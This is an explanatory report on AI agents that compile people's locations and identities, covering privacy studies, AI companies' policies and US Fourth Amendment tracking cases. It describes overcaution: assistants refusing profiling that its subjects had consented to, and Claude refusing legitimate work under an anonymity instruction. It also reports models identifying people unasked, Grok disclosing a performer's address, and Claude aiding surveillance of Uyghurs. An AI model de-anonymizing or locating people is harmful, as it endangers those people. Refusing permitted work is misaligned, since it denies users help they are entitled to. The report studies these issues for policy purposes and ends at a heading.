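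This experiment comes closer to locating a home than the earlier ones, but it does not show how often an agent would find a real person's home. The researchers planted the clues to compare methods under controlled conditions, not to estimate how many real accounts reveal an address. They report scores for broad groups of attributes, and the group that scored 0.56 includes education, occupation and income as well as home address. The daily routines are general descriptions, such as office hours and reading on the commute, so an agent could describe one perfectly without knowing where the person was on any particular day.

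### From a name to a profile

Joan's former partner would probably begin with her name. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the names and main affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. The agent searched, read the promising pages, and used what it learned to choose the next search. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, it produced an average of 96 facts per person, 93 percent of them correct. Human experts found only 15 facts in 18 minutes, but all were correct.

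A second test used 30 volunteers with more varied occupations and ages, who checked the results themselves. With GPT-4.1, the agent took about six minutes per person, and 92 percent of its facts were correct. Chen and colleagues summarize their results as over 90 percent accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3, but the $3 figure comes from the Gemini run, which took about 21 minutes per person. Either way, the search costs very little compared with an investigator's time.

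Most of these facts reveal little about where people go. The largest categories were accomplishments and online presence, and the agent also collected details of careers and relationships. Scientists are easy to profile because universities and conferences publish so much about them. Still, such profiles often include a workplace, which gives a searcher one of the two anchor points.

For one volunteer, the agent followed a link from the person's homepage to a social media account about hobbies, where the posts had dates and place tags. Many posts came from cafés around a workplace in one city, while the weekend posts repeatedly came from another city. The agent inferred the weekly commute and the location of the family home from this pattern, and estimated the person's wealth from the restaurants. The volunteer confirmed the conclusions and was shocked, because no single post contained them.

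### From an account to a name

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify people from their posts without seeing their names. They used 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, which let the researchers check the agent's answers. A model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts, and the agent then tried to identify the writers on the open web. It named 226 of them correctly, or 67 percent, and gave a wrong name for 25. In most of the remaining cases it gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

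The same team built a faster method for comparing whole collections of accounts. A model first summarizes what each person has disclosed. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers and uses them to quickly find the 100 closest candidates, from which a model picks the likeliest match. A stronger model then checks that match and rates its confidence in it. The team started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among some 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 percent of the proposed matches were right, the method found 45 percent of the owners, compared with 0.1 percent for an older statistical method.

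The success rate fell only slowly as the number of candidates grew. With a looser threshold, at which 90 percent of matches were right, the method found 68 percent of the owners among 1,000 accounts and 55 percent among 89,000. The amount a person had written mattered more. In a separate test on Reddit, the researchers split each person's comments about films into two artificial accounts. They matched 3 percent of people when only one film appeared in both accounts, and 48 percent when at least ten did.

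All the Hacker News users had once chosen to link their accounts to their real names, so they had little reason to be careful about what they wrote. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* makes the same point and also reports that the chatbot Grok revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012.

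These experiments produce only a name, not places, but a name allows the searches that Chen and colleagues describe. Someone who knew only Joan's forum username could try to find her name, then her employer and her street. If each of these three steps were right 90 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time.

### Wrong people, old addresses and confident guesses

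A search by name can easily mix up two people. Chen and colleagues write that it takes extensive effort to tell apart people with a name like John Smith, while an unusual username can lead straight to its owner. Their results for the volunteers suggest that the difficulty is real. Although 92 percent of the facts were correct, only 70 percent of the web addresses and 60 percent of the photographs passed the check. A web address could fail because the page had disappeared or was about somebody else. A photograph counted only if it was authentic and belonged to the right person.

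Because the profiles are long, they also contain a fair number of errors despite the high percentages. If 7 percent of 96 facts are wrong, a profile has about seven errors. Some, such as a wrong hobby, may do no harm, but a wrong address can send an angry visitor to a stranger's door.

An address can also be wrong because it is old. Web pages often have no clear date, and archived copies survive after the owner has corrected the original. Chen and colleagues' agent replaces an old fact when it finds a newer one, but only if somebody has published the newer one. If Joan moved without announcing it, a search for her name would still lead to her former home and whoever lives there now. The studies provide little evidence of how often this happens, because their accuracy figures do not separate former addresses from other mistakes, and the people Peng and colleagues invented each have one home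 and never move.

An agent can reduce its errors by checking its conclusions, though the benefit depends on how researchers measure success. When Peng and colleagues removed the part of their agent that verified evidence, the share of attributes it got at least partly right rose from 71 to 74 percent. But its exposure score fell from 0.55 to 0.50, because its answers became less specific or missed more sensitive details. An agent that guesses more would therefore score higher on a test that gives credit for any roughly correct answer.

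Lermen and colleagues expect accounts in the real world to be harder to identify, so their agent would name fewer people correctly but still give wrong names at about the same rate. Wrong names would therefore make up a larger share of its answers. The same would happen with the Swiss team's agent in a file with few identifiable people. The faster method for matching accounts can be set to propose a match only at higher confidence, but it then finds fewer people.

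### How much of this is a movement history

A movement history needs both places and dates. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) lists tracking people's movements among the dangers of locating photographs, but the photograph experiments scored each picture separately. If Joan posted ten pictures from ten different places, a model that performed as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in California would place about two of them within 564 meters. It might do better if several pictures showed the same street, since each could add a clue. The dates would also be uncertain, because people often post a picture days after taking it.

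The case of the volunteer whose commute the agent worked out is the closest any of these studies comes to a dated sequence of places. The researchers chose this single case as an illustration, and the volunteer had tagged the locations, so the agent did not have to recognize any streets. The volunteer confirmed where they usually work and spend weekends, not where they were on particular days.

Public traces seem to reveal a person's routines better than their movements. Joan's posts, race result and choir pictures place her somewhere on five days in March, while a phone location file could cover the other 26 as well. The difference may hardly matter to a stalker, because knowing that Joan sings in the church hall on Wednesdays is enough to find her there next week. But a detective who needs to know whether she was near a particular building on the afternoon of 17 March would learn nothing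 from her posts, and would have to look for a phone record or camera footage.

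## How AI assistants handle requests to locate a person

Joan's former partner would probably type his question into a commercial assistant rather than build his own agent, and the company that runs the assistant could refuse to answer. AI companies publish rules about such requests, train their models to decline some of them, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. These measures depend on distinguishing harmful requests from ordinary ones.

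### What the companies prohibit

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers its Claude models, prohibits tracking people without their consent by monitoring their location, movements, online activities or associations. The ban includes "analysis of previously collected data", so it applies to purchased phone-location data and old posts as well as live tracking. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, and they are based partly on cases the company saw over the past year of users conducting surveillance.

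The policy also bans users from unmasking or locating people from anonymous activity, or compiling dossiers on them, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". This includes doxxing, which means publishing someone's address or other private details to expose them to harassment. Anthropic allows tracking that the person has agreed to, and journalism within these limits. It does not allow police to use Claude to monitor people in investigations, though it can negotiate different terms with government customers.

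The former partner would clearly break these rules if he asked for a record of Joan's evenings. A single request for her address is harder to classify, because asking once is not obviously monitoring. The policy separately protects "non-public contact details", but Joan's address may be in a public directory. Whether he may ask for her address therefore seems to depend on why he wants it.

SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, runs the chatbot Grok and puts more weight on the user's freedom. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in effect since 14 August, states the aim of maximizing users' control while keeping their use lawful, responsible and safe. An earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, listed spying, stalking and doxing as examples of illegal activity and separately prohibited harming people. US law often permits people to collect public traces, so a ban on illegal activity often doesn't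 cover it. Anthropic's wording can prohibit a search even when it is lawful.

### Refusals in practice

*Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, by Lin, Pi and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies as sharply limiting invasive profiling and unauthorized surveillance. In February 2026, the researchers gave commercial assistants only a person's name and asked for a profile with sources. Claude and ChatGPT's Deep Research mode often refused, but the researchers did not report a refusal rate.

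Everyone named in the requests had consented, so each refusal blocked a search that its subject had approved. The assistant had no way to confirm that consent.

The researchers also built their own agent on Alibaba's Qwen models, and it completed profiles of ten consenting people. About 81 percent of its claims were correct, and it found 73 percent of the facts on a list that the subjects had checked. A human analyst scored 95 and 93 percent on the same measures but needed more than four hours, compared with an hour and a half for the agent. Current models can therefore do the task, and the commercial assistants refused it because their developers had decided that they should.

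### Identifying people when nobody asked

To refuse, a model must also detect that it is about to identify someone. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong et al., 2026) tests whether models link anonymous records to particular people, both when asked to and when not asked.

The researchers began with a re-identification from 2008, which used film ratings that Netflix had released without names for a contest. They drew 1,000 users at random, took a few ratings from one user's history, and altered some of the scores and dates. An agent had to find that user's full record among the 1,000. Given two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.0 percent for the 2008 method.

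That comparison is the one most favorable to the agent. When the older method allowed for date errors of up to 21 days, the largest the researchers had introduced, instead of 14, it scored 60.2 percent, compared with 53.3 percent for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, both models and the older method scored above 97 percent. The records had no names, so the agent was picking a numbered record from a list that certainly contained the right one. The experiment shows that a few instructions in plain English can replace a specialist's program, but it doesn't measure how often an agent could name a stranger.

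In a second experiment, Ko and colleagues asked a Gemini agent with web access to name the people behind 40 search histories, taken from logs that the internet company AOL released in 2006. In ten cases, the agent proposed a specific person and the researchers could confirm the match from public evidence. They had chosen histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, so the rate for ordinary users is probably far lower than one in four.

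To test what happens without a request, the researchers built a benchmark called InferLink. Each test has two tables of ten invented people, one with identities and one without. Exactly one person appears in both and can be matched using five shared columns. Depending on the test, these columns describe personal traits, places and times, or a mixture. The researchers made 60 pairs of tables and used each pair with three different requests. The table shows how often each model identified the person.

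| What the user asked for | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer to a business question | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Anyone who appears in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| One particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

One of the business questions was whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Nobody had asked the models to identify anyone, but Claude 4.5 identified the person in 46 of the 60 cases and GPT-5 in eight. A company that checks only users' requests would miss these identifications, because they first appear in the model's answer.

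The design of the test probably raised these numbers. Ko and colleagues kept only tasks that required both tables, so each task gave the model a reason to match the records. A real customer file would also contain thousands of people, some with nearly identical records. All three models date from 2025, and later models may behave differently.

The models rarely refused, even when the user openly asked for an identification. Claude 4.5 declined no more than two of the 20 requests in any group. For GPT-5, the main exception was requests that named a target and gave places and times as clues. It declined five of 20 of these, but none when the user asked for anyone who matched the same clues. Ko and colleagues suspect that a named target combined with locations looks more like surveillance, which safety training teaches models to avoid. Five refusals are too few to establish this, but requests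 that combine a name with locations matter most for Joan.

These results don't necessarily contradict the San Diego observation, because the tests were quite different. Lin and colleagues asked consumer products to profile real people by name, while Ko and colleagues gave models office tasks with invented records.

### The same question from different people

A request to locate someone can consist entirely of ordinary lookups. Most people who open the results of a ten-kilometre race want to know how a friend did, and most people who read a dental practice's staff page want an appointment. An assistant that judged each lookup separately would have no reason to stop. The danger to the person being located comes from combining the results, and the assistant may not see that danger until it has done most of the work.

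Even the full question may not show why the user is asking. Joan Tillery's former partner might ask where she lives, but so might a reporter who wants her response to an allegation, or a process server who has to hand her court papers. Tillery might also ask, to learn what a stranger could find about her. The assistant can ask for a reason, but a stalker can easily invent one, and the assistant usually has only the user's messages to judge by.

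Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant for somebody's home address, and ten of them intend harm. If the assistant refuses 90 percent of the harmful requests and 10 percent of the others, it turns away nine people who intend harm and 99 who don't. With these invented numbers, 11 of every 12 refusals are mistakes.

Refusing may still be worth it, because a mistaken refusal wastes a process server's afternoon, while a mistaken answer could put Joan in danger. However, a refusal protects her less than one might infer from the numbers, because her former partner could still search by hand. Refusals are probably better at stopping people who give up easily or who want to find hundreds of people.

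Assistants that refuse too many requests can also hurt the people the rules should protect. Chen and colleagues analyzed public comments about a case in which AI search tools had compiled students' personal details, and found that many commenters felt helpless. They argue that people need a way to see what others can learn about them. If an assistant refuses Joan's request to search for her own name, she may not discover that her employer's website lists the days she works.

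Ko and colleagues also measured how the models' usefulness changed under a standing instruction to protect anonymity and refuse to identify individuals. When users asked the models to identify a particular person, GPT-5's identification rate fell from 85 to 2 percent, and Claude 4.5's from 98 to 3 percent. GPT-5's task completion rate fell only from 87 to 82 percent, but Claude 4.5's fell from 99 to 45 percent because it also refused legitimate work. GPT-5's result suggests that a company can prevent most identifications without making the assistant much less useful, at least on small tables.

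A company could also check who its users are. Anthropic already lets users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. A similar program might suit process servers and newspapers, but someone who has just left a violent partner is unlikely to apply for permission to look herself up. The assistant could also give a partial answer, such as telling the reporter how to reach Joan through her employer without giving her street. The process server, who has to find her in person, might be able to use the same answer, but so might the former partner.

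### Where a limit could sit

The model is the natural place for a first limit because it processes the whole request and can detect when a series of lookups is becoming a dossier. It can also withhold an identification that nobody requested. But it may not have access to the user's other conversations, and it cannot verify what users say about themselves.

A company could exclude residential directories from its assistant's searches, or remove street addresses from the results, without having to judge a user's intentions. These limits would have hindered the Swiss team's agent, which relied on such directories. They would also block the process server, and would not stop a model from recognizing a street in a photograph without searching. The company also could not easily exclude pages like Joan's staff listing, which reveals her workplace but exists to help patients.

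A company that monitors accounts can find patterns that no single request reveals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account whose user was building a commercial surveillance platform. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each writer's location, demographic group and political leanings. One batch could pass for market research, but the account as a whole showed that the platform was mapping where people from Iran and the Persian Gulf region lived and sorting them into supporters and opponents of the government. Anthropic found the platform at the pilot stage and banned the account in June 2026.

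Anthropic later caught another operation, in which a user apparently working for the Chinese government tracked Uyghurs in Syria and tried to recruit them. Claude declined several requests, including some for help with covert interrogation. But it helped to profile people and locate Uyghur businesses before the company intervened, and a ban cannot remove information a user already has.

The surveillance cases that Anthropic describes mostly involve state-linked groups and commercial vendors, whose heavy use creates a detectable pattern, while someone who asks a single question to find a former partner leaves almost no pattern. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but that total covers every kind of violation and does not show how many users were trying to locate a person.

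Monitoring itself reduces users' privacy, because the company has to examine what they tell their assistants. Ko and colleagues removed names and other direct identifiers from 30 ChatGPT conversations collected within their group. A Gemini agent still identified one member of the group by combining details from the conversations with public records.

None of these company controls works well when people run a model on their own machines. Anyone can download the Qwen models that Lin and colleagues used. The San Diego team used them through an online service, but a user with powerful enough hardware can run them without one. The developer can still train a model to refuse some requests, but it cannot monitor how people use a downloaded copy or close their accounts.

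A model on a private computer still has to get its information from somewhere, so the sources' access limits still apply. Lin and colleagues could not confirm one person's link to a startup because a professional networking site restricted access. They also left out many company and vehicle records, which were behind paywalls or open only to people with professional credentials. A directory that limits automated lookups would slow any agent, no matter who built it.

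Publishers can also reveal less. Chen and colleagues recommend removing hidden data from files and making it harder to connect one page with another. Joan's employer could keep her name on its website and delete her working days, and the running club could leave out home towns. But publishers usually have reasons for posting this information, and the law requires some registers to stay open. Deleting a page may also come too late, since Chen and colleagues found that AI search tools could still return people's details, including phone numbers, after the original posts had gone. They reported the problem to the platforms, and only one indicated that it intended to act.

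## US location-tracking cases from the radio beeper to phone-carrier records

AI companies and websites can limit how people use their services, but police must also obey the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court had applied it to several tracking tools before AI agents existed. Of four such cases decided between 1983 and 2018, two concern radio beepers, one a GPS device and one phone-carrier records. In each, the justices compared what the tool gave the police with what officers could have learned by following the suspect.

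### A beeper on the road

*United States v. Knotts* (1983) began when 3M told Minnesota narcotics investigators that a former employee had been stealing chemicals useful for making drugs. Officers saw him buying similar chemicals from another company. With that company's consent, they hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a container of chloroform that he then bought. They followed the container by sight and radio signal to the house of a second man, who drove it toward Wisconsin. When he began driving evasively, the officers stopped following him and lost the signal. About an hour later, a receiver in a helicopter picked it up again near a cabin occupied by Knotts. The officers watched the cabin on and off for three days, obtained a warrant and found a drug laboratory.

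No justice dissented from the holding that monitoring the beeper was not a search. Justice Rehnquist wrote that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one place to another, because he had "voluntarily conveyed to anyone who wanted to look" which roads he took, where he stopped and where he ended up. Rehnquist considered it irrelevant that the officers had lost sight of the car, since police could have followed it to its destination.

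Knotts's lawyer warned that this reasoning would allow 24-hour surveillance of any citizen without a judge's knowledge. Rehnquist saw little sign of such abuse. He wrote that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever appeared, the Court could decide then whether different principles applied. He answered the complaint that beepers made the police more effective by writing, "We have never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality". The two remarks are hard to reconcile when a tool is efficient enough for police to use on everyone.

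### A beeper in the house

A year later, *United States v. Karo* (1984) dealt with a beeper that was taken indoors. Federal drug agents learned that Karo and two other men had ordered 50 gallons of ether, which an informant said they would use to extract cocaine from imported clothing. The agents put a beeper in one of the ether cans. Over the next few months, the ether moved through several houses and two storage facilities to a rented house in Taos, New Mexico. The agents did not watch that house closely for fear of being noticed, but the beeper's signal showed that the can was still inside, and they used this to get a search warrant.

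The Supreme Court held that monitoring the beeper inside the house was a search. Justice White reasoned that an agent would have needed a warrant to enter secretly and check whether the can was there, and the beeper had revealed the same fact without anyone entering.

White treated one of the storage facilities differently because the beeper showed only that the ether was somewhere in the building. Agents found the right locker by the smell of the ether, so using the beeper was not a search of the locker. White wrote that the result would have been different if the beeper had identified the locker. The precision of a device can therefore determine whether using it is a search. The government won the case anyway, because its warrant application contained enough other evidence.

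White also held that giving Karo a can with an unmonitored beeper was not a search, because it created only the potential for an invasion of privacy. By that reasoning, police who own software that could trace Joan Tillery's movements do not search her unless they use it.

### Twenty-eight days of GPS

After these two cases, police could use a beeper to follow a suspect on public roads but needed a warrant to learn what was inside a home. The Court had not said whether the length of the tracking mattered. That question arose in the case of Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner suspected of dealing cocaine. In 2005, investigators obtained a warrant to put a GPS device on the Jeep he drove. The warrant required them to install it in the District of Columbia within ten days, but they installed it in Maryland on the eleventh day. The government therefore had to argue that it had not needed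 a warrant.

The device tracked the Jeep to within 50 to 100 feet for 28 days and sent back more than 2,000 pages of data. The data connected Jones to a house containing 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to life in prison.

In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed Jones's conviction. Judge Douglas Ginsburg found that Jones had not actually exposed a month of movements to the public, because a stranger might see one trip but the likelihood that anyone would observe them all was "effectively nil". He also concluded that exposing each trip separately did not expose the whole month, because the whole reveals more than the individual trips. The ACLU's *Win Against Warrantless GPS Tracking* quotes his examples of what the whole can reveal, including whether someone goes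 to church every week, drinks heavily or is receiving medical treatment.

This reasoning became known as the mosaic theory, the view that many observations, each lawful alone, can together amount to a search. In a passage that the blog emptywheel reproduces, Ginsburg took the image from national security cases, where the government argues that it must keep apparently trivial documents secret because an informed reader could combine them with others.

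The full D.C. Circuit voted five to four against rehearing *USA v. Jones*, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Judge Sentelle's dissent argued that tracking a car by GPS was not materially different from tracking it by beeper. He thought Jones's movements were exposed even if no single person saw all of them. He also did not see how Jones could have a reasonable expectation of privacy in all his trips together if he had none in any one trip.

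Sentelle's argument is strong if privacy depends on concealment, since adding one exposed fact to another conceals neither, but weaker if it depends on what an observer learns. A home block and a workplace can together identify someone whom neither identifies alone. But this shows only that the total reveals more, and Ginsburg still had to explain why Jones could expect it to stay private. In *Maynard*, he reasoned that nobody was likely to see all of Jones's movements, whereas the Court in *Knotts* had considered what an observer could see.

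All nine justices agreed in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that the police had conducted a search, but disagreed about why. Justice Scalia, writing for five of them, relied on property. The government had physically intruded on Jones's vehicle to obtain information, and the Fourth Amendment protects people's "effects", which include vehicles. *Knotts* was different because the officers had put the beeper in the chloroform container before it came into Knotts's possession. Scalia left open whether the same tracking would be a search without a trespass. His rule would not protect Joan from a detective who reads her posts, because the detective touches nothing she owns.

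Justice Alito and three others thought the four weeks of tracking mattered more than the attachment of a small GPS device to the car, which the majority had emphasized. Under the majority's rule, attaching the device to track even a brief trip would be a search, but following the same car for much longer with unmarked cars and aircraft would not. The rule would also offer no protection if the government persuaded manufacturers to build a tracker into every car. Alito would have held that people can expect short-term monitoring on public streets, but not long-term GPS monitoring "in investigations of most offenses".

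Justice Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but also agreed with Alito about long-term monitoring. Welty's *The Supreme Court on GPS Tracking* therefore counted five votes for the view that prolonged GPS tracking is a search even without a trespass. Sotomayor also worried about shorter tracking, because a single trip to a psychiatrist or a union meeting can be revealing. She would ask whether people reasonably expect the government to record and aggregate their movements in a way that lets it learn their beliefs and habits "more or less at will".

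### A week of phone-carrier records

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority adopted the view that those five justices had expressed. Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack stores suspected Timothy Carpenter and obtained his cell-site location information without a search warrant. Phone carriers keep these records, which show which cell sites a phone connected to and when. One carrier supplied 127 days of records, and the police obtained an order requiring another to supply seven. The U.S. Supreme Court later wrote in *Chatrie* that the records logged Carpenter's location an average of 101 times a day, but that each entry placed him only within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles.

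The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", including those in public. *Knotts* had found no such expectation in a single car journey, so after *Carpenter* a person could have a strong claim to privacy in a week of drives but none in one drive across town.

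Roberts considered phone records even more intrusive than GPS tracking of a car because people leave their cars but carry their phones almost everywhere, including into homes and doctors' offices. He also noted that carriers keep records on everyone, so the police can wait until they suspect someone and then look up where he went. Roberts declined to apply the third-party doctrine to these records.

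Roberts described the decision as narrow and said it did not call into question conventional tools such as security cameras. He spoke of the whole of a person's movements, much as Ginsburg had, but did not adopt the mosaic theory by name. He also left open whether obtaining less than seven days of records was a search. In 2026, the Court held that obtaining even two hours of phone locations from Google was a search.

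Justice Kennedy's dissent called the seven-day line arbitrary and pointed to bank records, which police can still obtain without a warrant. A person's payments can show which churches and parties she gives to and whether she has seen a psychiatrist. The majority could distinguish location records on the ground that people can't avoid creating them without giving up their phones, though living without a bank card is not much easier. Kennedy's comparison suggests that if aggregation makes location records private, it should make many other kinds of records private too.

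### Kerr's objections and the replies

On the day of the *Maynard* decision, the law professor Orin Kerr wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Introduces "Mosaic Theory" Of Fourth Amendment* that he did not think a mosaic theory could work. He objected partly that nobody could say when a mosaic begins. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Rules Against Long Term Warrantless GPS Tracking Of Suspect* (2010) quotes him asking whether two weeks would be too long, or a week, a day or an hour. Scalia raised the same difficulty in *Jones*, asking about two days of monitoring for a suspected seller of stolen electronics and six months for a suspected terrorist. He found no precedent for making the definition of a search depend on the crime.

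Alito replied that the police had surely crossed the line before the end of the fourth week, and that officers who are unsure can always seek a warrant. Courts can also set a specific length of time, as *Carpenter* did for carrier records and as they have done elsewhere in criminal procedure. For example, a judge must generally review the grounds for a warrantless arrest within 48 hours.

Counting days works reasonably well for a device or phone that records continuously, but badly for public traces. Joan's traces cover five days in March, spread over four weeks. A court could count that as five days of surveillance or as 28, and neither number measures how much a reader learns.

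Kerr also asked, in his 2012 law review article *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, which observations a court should count together. This is difficult to decide in a case like Jones, where officers tracked the Jeep, watched Jones's nightclub, aimed a camera at its front door, recorded the numbers he dialed and tapped his phone. Counting all of this as one mosaic could turn almost any thorough investigation into a search, because detectives routinely combine evidence from different sources. But if a court counts each method separately, the police could keep every method below the limit and combine the results themselves.

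*Carpenter* avoids the problem because it concerns one kind of record that is nearly complete by itself. That gives officers a rule they can follow, but it does not cover a movement history that an AI agent assembles from 20 websites, each holding only a fragment. None of the replies to Kerr satisfactorily resolves that case.

His remaining objection is that an officer can't know in advance whether a day of tracking will count as part of a search. Under *Maynard*, police who track a car for one day and stop have not conducted a search, but if they continue for a month, the first day becomes part of one. Techdirt quotes Kerr as calling this "retroactive unconstitutionality".

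The government had made a similar complaint in *Karo*, arguing that officers cannot know beforehand whether a beeper will end up inside a house, so they would need a warrant almost every time they used one. White called this "hardly a compelling argument" against requiring warrants. Leckar (2010), the lawyer who represented Jones on appeal, relied on *Karo* when he opposed a rehearing of *Maynard*. An officer who plans to leave a GPS device on a car indefinitely can likewise ask a judge first.

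A court could also exclude only part of the evidence. In *Karo*, the justices disregarded what the beeper had revealed inside the Taos house and kept the rest. This approach is harder to apply under the mosaic theory, in which the whole month of tracking is the invasion of privacy. A judge who excluded only the last two weeks would have to explain why the first two were not part of that invasion.

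Stored records cause less difficulty because an officer has to specify the dates before receiving anything. Kerr (2011), in *Applying the Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment to Disclosure of Stored Records*, reported that the question of how much is enough to cross the legal limit had recently come up in an application to a magistrate judge. The officer may not know the limit but knows how many days the request covers, and an appeals court can settle the limit for everyone.

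Like the agents in *Karo*, a detective who asks an AI agent where Joan spends her evenings doesn't know beforehand whether the answer will contain one choir practice or three years of her movements. A department could require a warrant before anyone asks such a question, but it would then need warrants for some searches that find almost nothing and for work that a detective may now do by hand without one.

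### The protection that expense provided

Alito's concurrence in *Jones* explains why a month of tracking might be a search even if every trip was in public. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car constantly for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft. Only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense, so people could assume the police would not do it to them. Even the beepers of the 1980s had a limited range, so officers had to stay close to the car.

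To see the scale, suppose that following one person takes five officers at a time, each costing $50 an hour. Four weeks of constant surveillance would cost:

5 officers × 24 hours × 28 days × $50 = $168,000

The figures are invented, but at around this price a police department would have to choose its targets carefully. The expense also made surveillance hard to hide from supervisors, because they had to assign the officers. Sotomayor added that GPS monitoring is cheap and secret, so it escapes two ordinary checks on police abuse, "limited police resources and community hostility".

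Scalia pointed out that under the Court's earlier cases, a large team could probably have watched Jones for four weeks without conducting a search. The cost argument also explains why police should need a warrant to collect the same information with a machine. On Alito's reasoning, the team's expense already limited how often the police would watch someone this way, and a warrant requirement replaces that limit when the expense disappears.

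However, almost every police tool saves money. Radios and patrol cars let fewer officers cover more ground, and nobody thinks using them requires a warrant. *Knotts* treated the beeper as another such improvement. Anyone who relies on the cost argument therefore has to distinguish tools that help officers do their usual work faster from tools that let them do work they could never have afforded. The *Jones* concurrences identify one clear example of the second kind but give no general test.

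Expectations of privacy can also change as tracking becomes cheaper. Alito acknowledged that people may accept less privacy in exchange for convenience, or come to see the loss as inevitable. If everyone knows that an AI agent can compile a person's movements for a few dollars, a prosecutor could argue that nobody can reasonably expect those movements to stay private. Scalia and Alito both accepted a principle in *Jones* that partly answers this argument. Judges must preserve the degree of privacy against government that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted, even if surveillance later becomes cheaper. This standard is hard to apply because satellite tracking and online photographs did not exist in 1791.

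Alito did not think that cheap tracking always calls for a new constitutional rule. He wrote in *Jones* that legislation may be the best solution when technology changes dramatically, because legislators can draw detailed lines. He dissented in *Carpenter*, although the majority quoted his argument about cost. He thought that an order requiring a company to produce its own records was not a search of the customer, however much the records revealed.

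### Practical obscurity

The Supreme Court had considered a related protection in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), a case about access to government records. A CBS journalist and the Reporters Committee had asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of a family whose company had allegedly obtained defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI kept "rap sheets", which list a person's arrests, charges and convictions, on more than 24 million people. Much of this information was already public but scattered among courthouses and police stations around the country.

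The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold law enforcement records if releasing them could reasonably be expected to invade someone's privacy without justification. The Court held that this exception covered the rap sheet of the one family member still at issue. Justice Stevens saw a "vast difference" between records that a person might find by searching diligently across the country and a computerized summary in one place. He described the scattered records as having "practical obscurity". Ginsburg drew on this decision in *Maynard* when he compared a month of someone's movements to a rap sheet.

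Practical obscurity fits Joan's situation better than the difficulty of following a car does. Nobody has to follow her to learn about the bus stop, the race and the choir, because the records already exist. Her privacy depended on how hard it was to find them and realize that they concerned the same person. A court that applied Stevens's reasoning to her could recognize a privacy interest in the compiled movement history without declaring any single post private.

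But Stevens was interpreting a statute about what agencies must release, and he noted that the constitutional question was different. The decision allowed the FBI to withhold its summary, but it did not prevent a reporter from visiting the courthouses and writing another, or require police to get a warrant before compiling one.

It is also unclear whether scattered records remain practically obscure once an AI agent can search them in minutes. A government lawyer could argue that they do not, so Joan has lost any privacy interest she had. Joan's lawyer could reply that Stevens was worried because computers could collect and keep information that people would otherwise have forgotten, and that better computers strengthen his concern. The opinion better supports Joan's lawyer, but Stevens was writing about a file that the government had compiled and could withhold. An agent creates its summary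 only on request, from pages that remain public.

A broad rule against compiling public records would also have drawbacks. The requesters in *Reporters Committee* were investigating possible corruption, and they lost. The Fourth Amendment cases restrict only the government, but recognizing a privacy interest in compiled records can also limit what journalists and voters learn about the people they want to hold to account.

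### A detective with an AI agent

Suppose a detective asks an AI agent to reconstruct Joan's movements in March from public websites. The government could rely on *Knotts*, since anyone could have seen each item and the agent only made the detective more efficient. It could also distinguish *Carpenter*, because the agent locates Joan on only a few days and she chose to write some of the posts.

Joan's lawyer would have better arguments about the items that other people published. The lawyer could also argue that an agent can search years of old posts about someone who was not a suspect when the posts were written. This resembles the ability to look into the past that troubled Roberts, most closely for people with a large online presence and only weakly for those who rarely appear online.

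The cost argument helps Joan only a little, because a detective could have read her posts by hand in an afternoon or two. The agent saves some labor but doesn't make an otherwise unaffordable investigation possible. The argument is much stronger if the department asks for the movements of all 10,000 people in her town. Spending one eight-hour day reading about each of them would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 years for one full-time detective. That is closer to the dragnet that Rehnquist put off considering in 1983, although the department would be reading public pages instead of following anyone.

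## Chatrie v. United States and two hours of phone location

After *Carpenter*, police needed a warrant to get seven days of a suspect's phone-carrier records, but it was unclear whether they needed one for an afternoon. The U.S. Supreme Court settled that question on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, holding by six votes to three that police had conducted a search when they obtained two hours of phone locations from Google. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, refused to exempt even a short period of tracking from the Fourth Amendment. That would help someone like Joan Tillery, whose public traces cover only a few days. But Kagan also distinguished *Knotts*, the 1983 beeper case, partly because the police there had followed a car on public roads. A prosecutor could argue that everything an AI agent reads about Joan is public too.

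### The robbery and the three-step warrant

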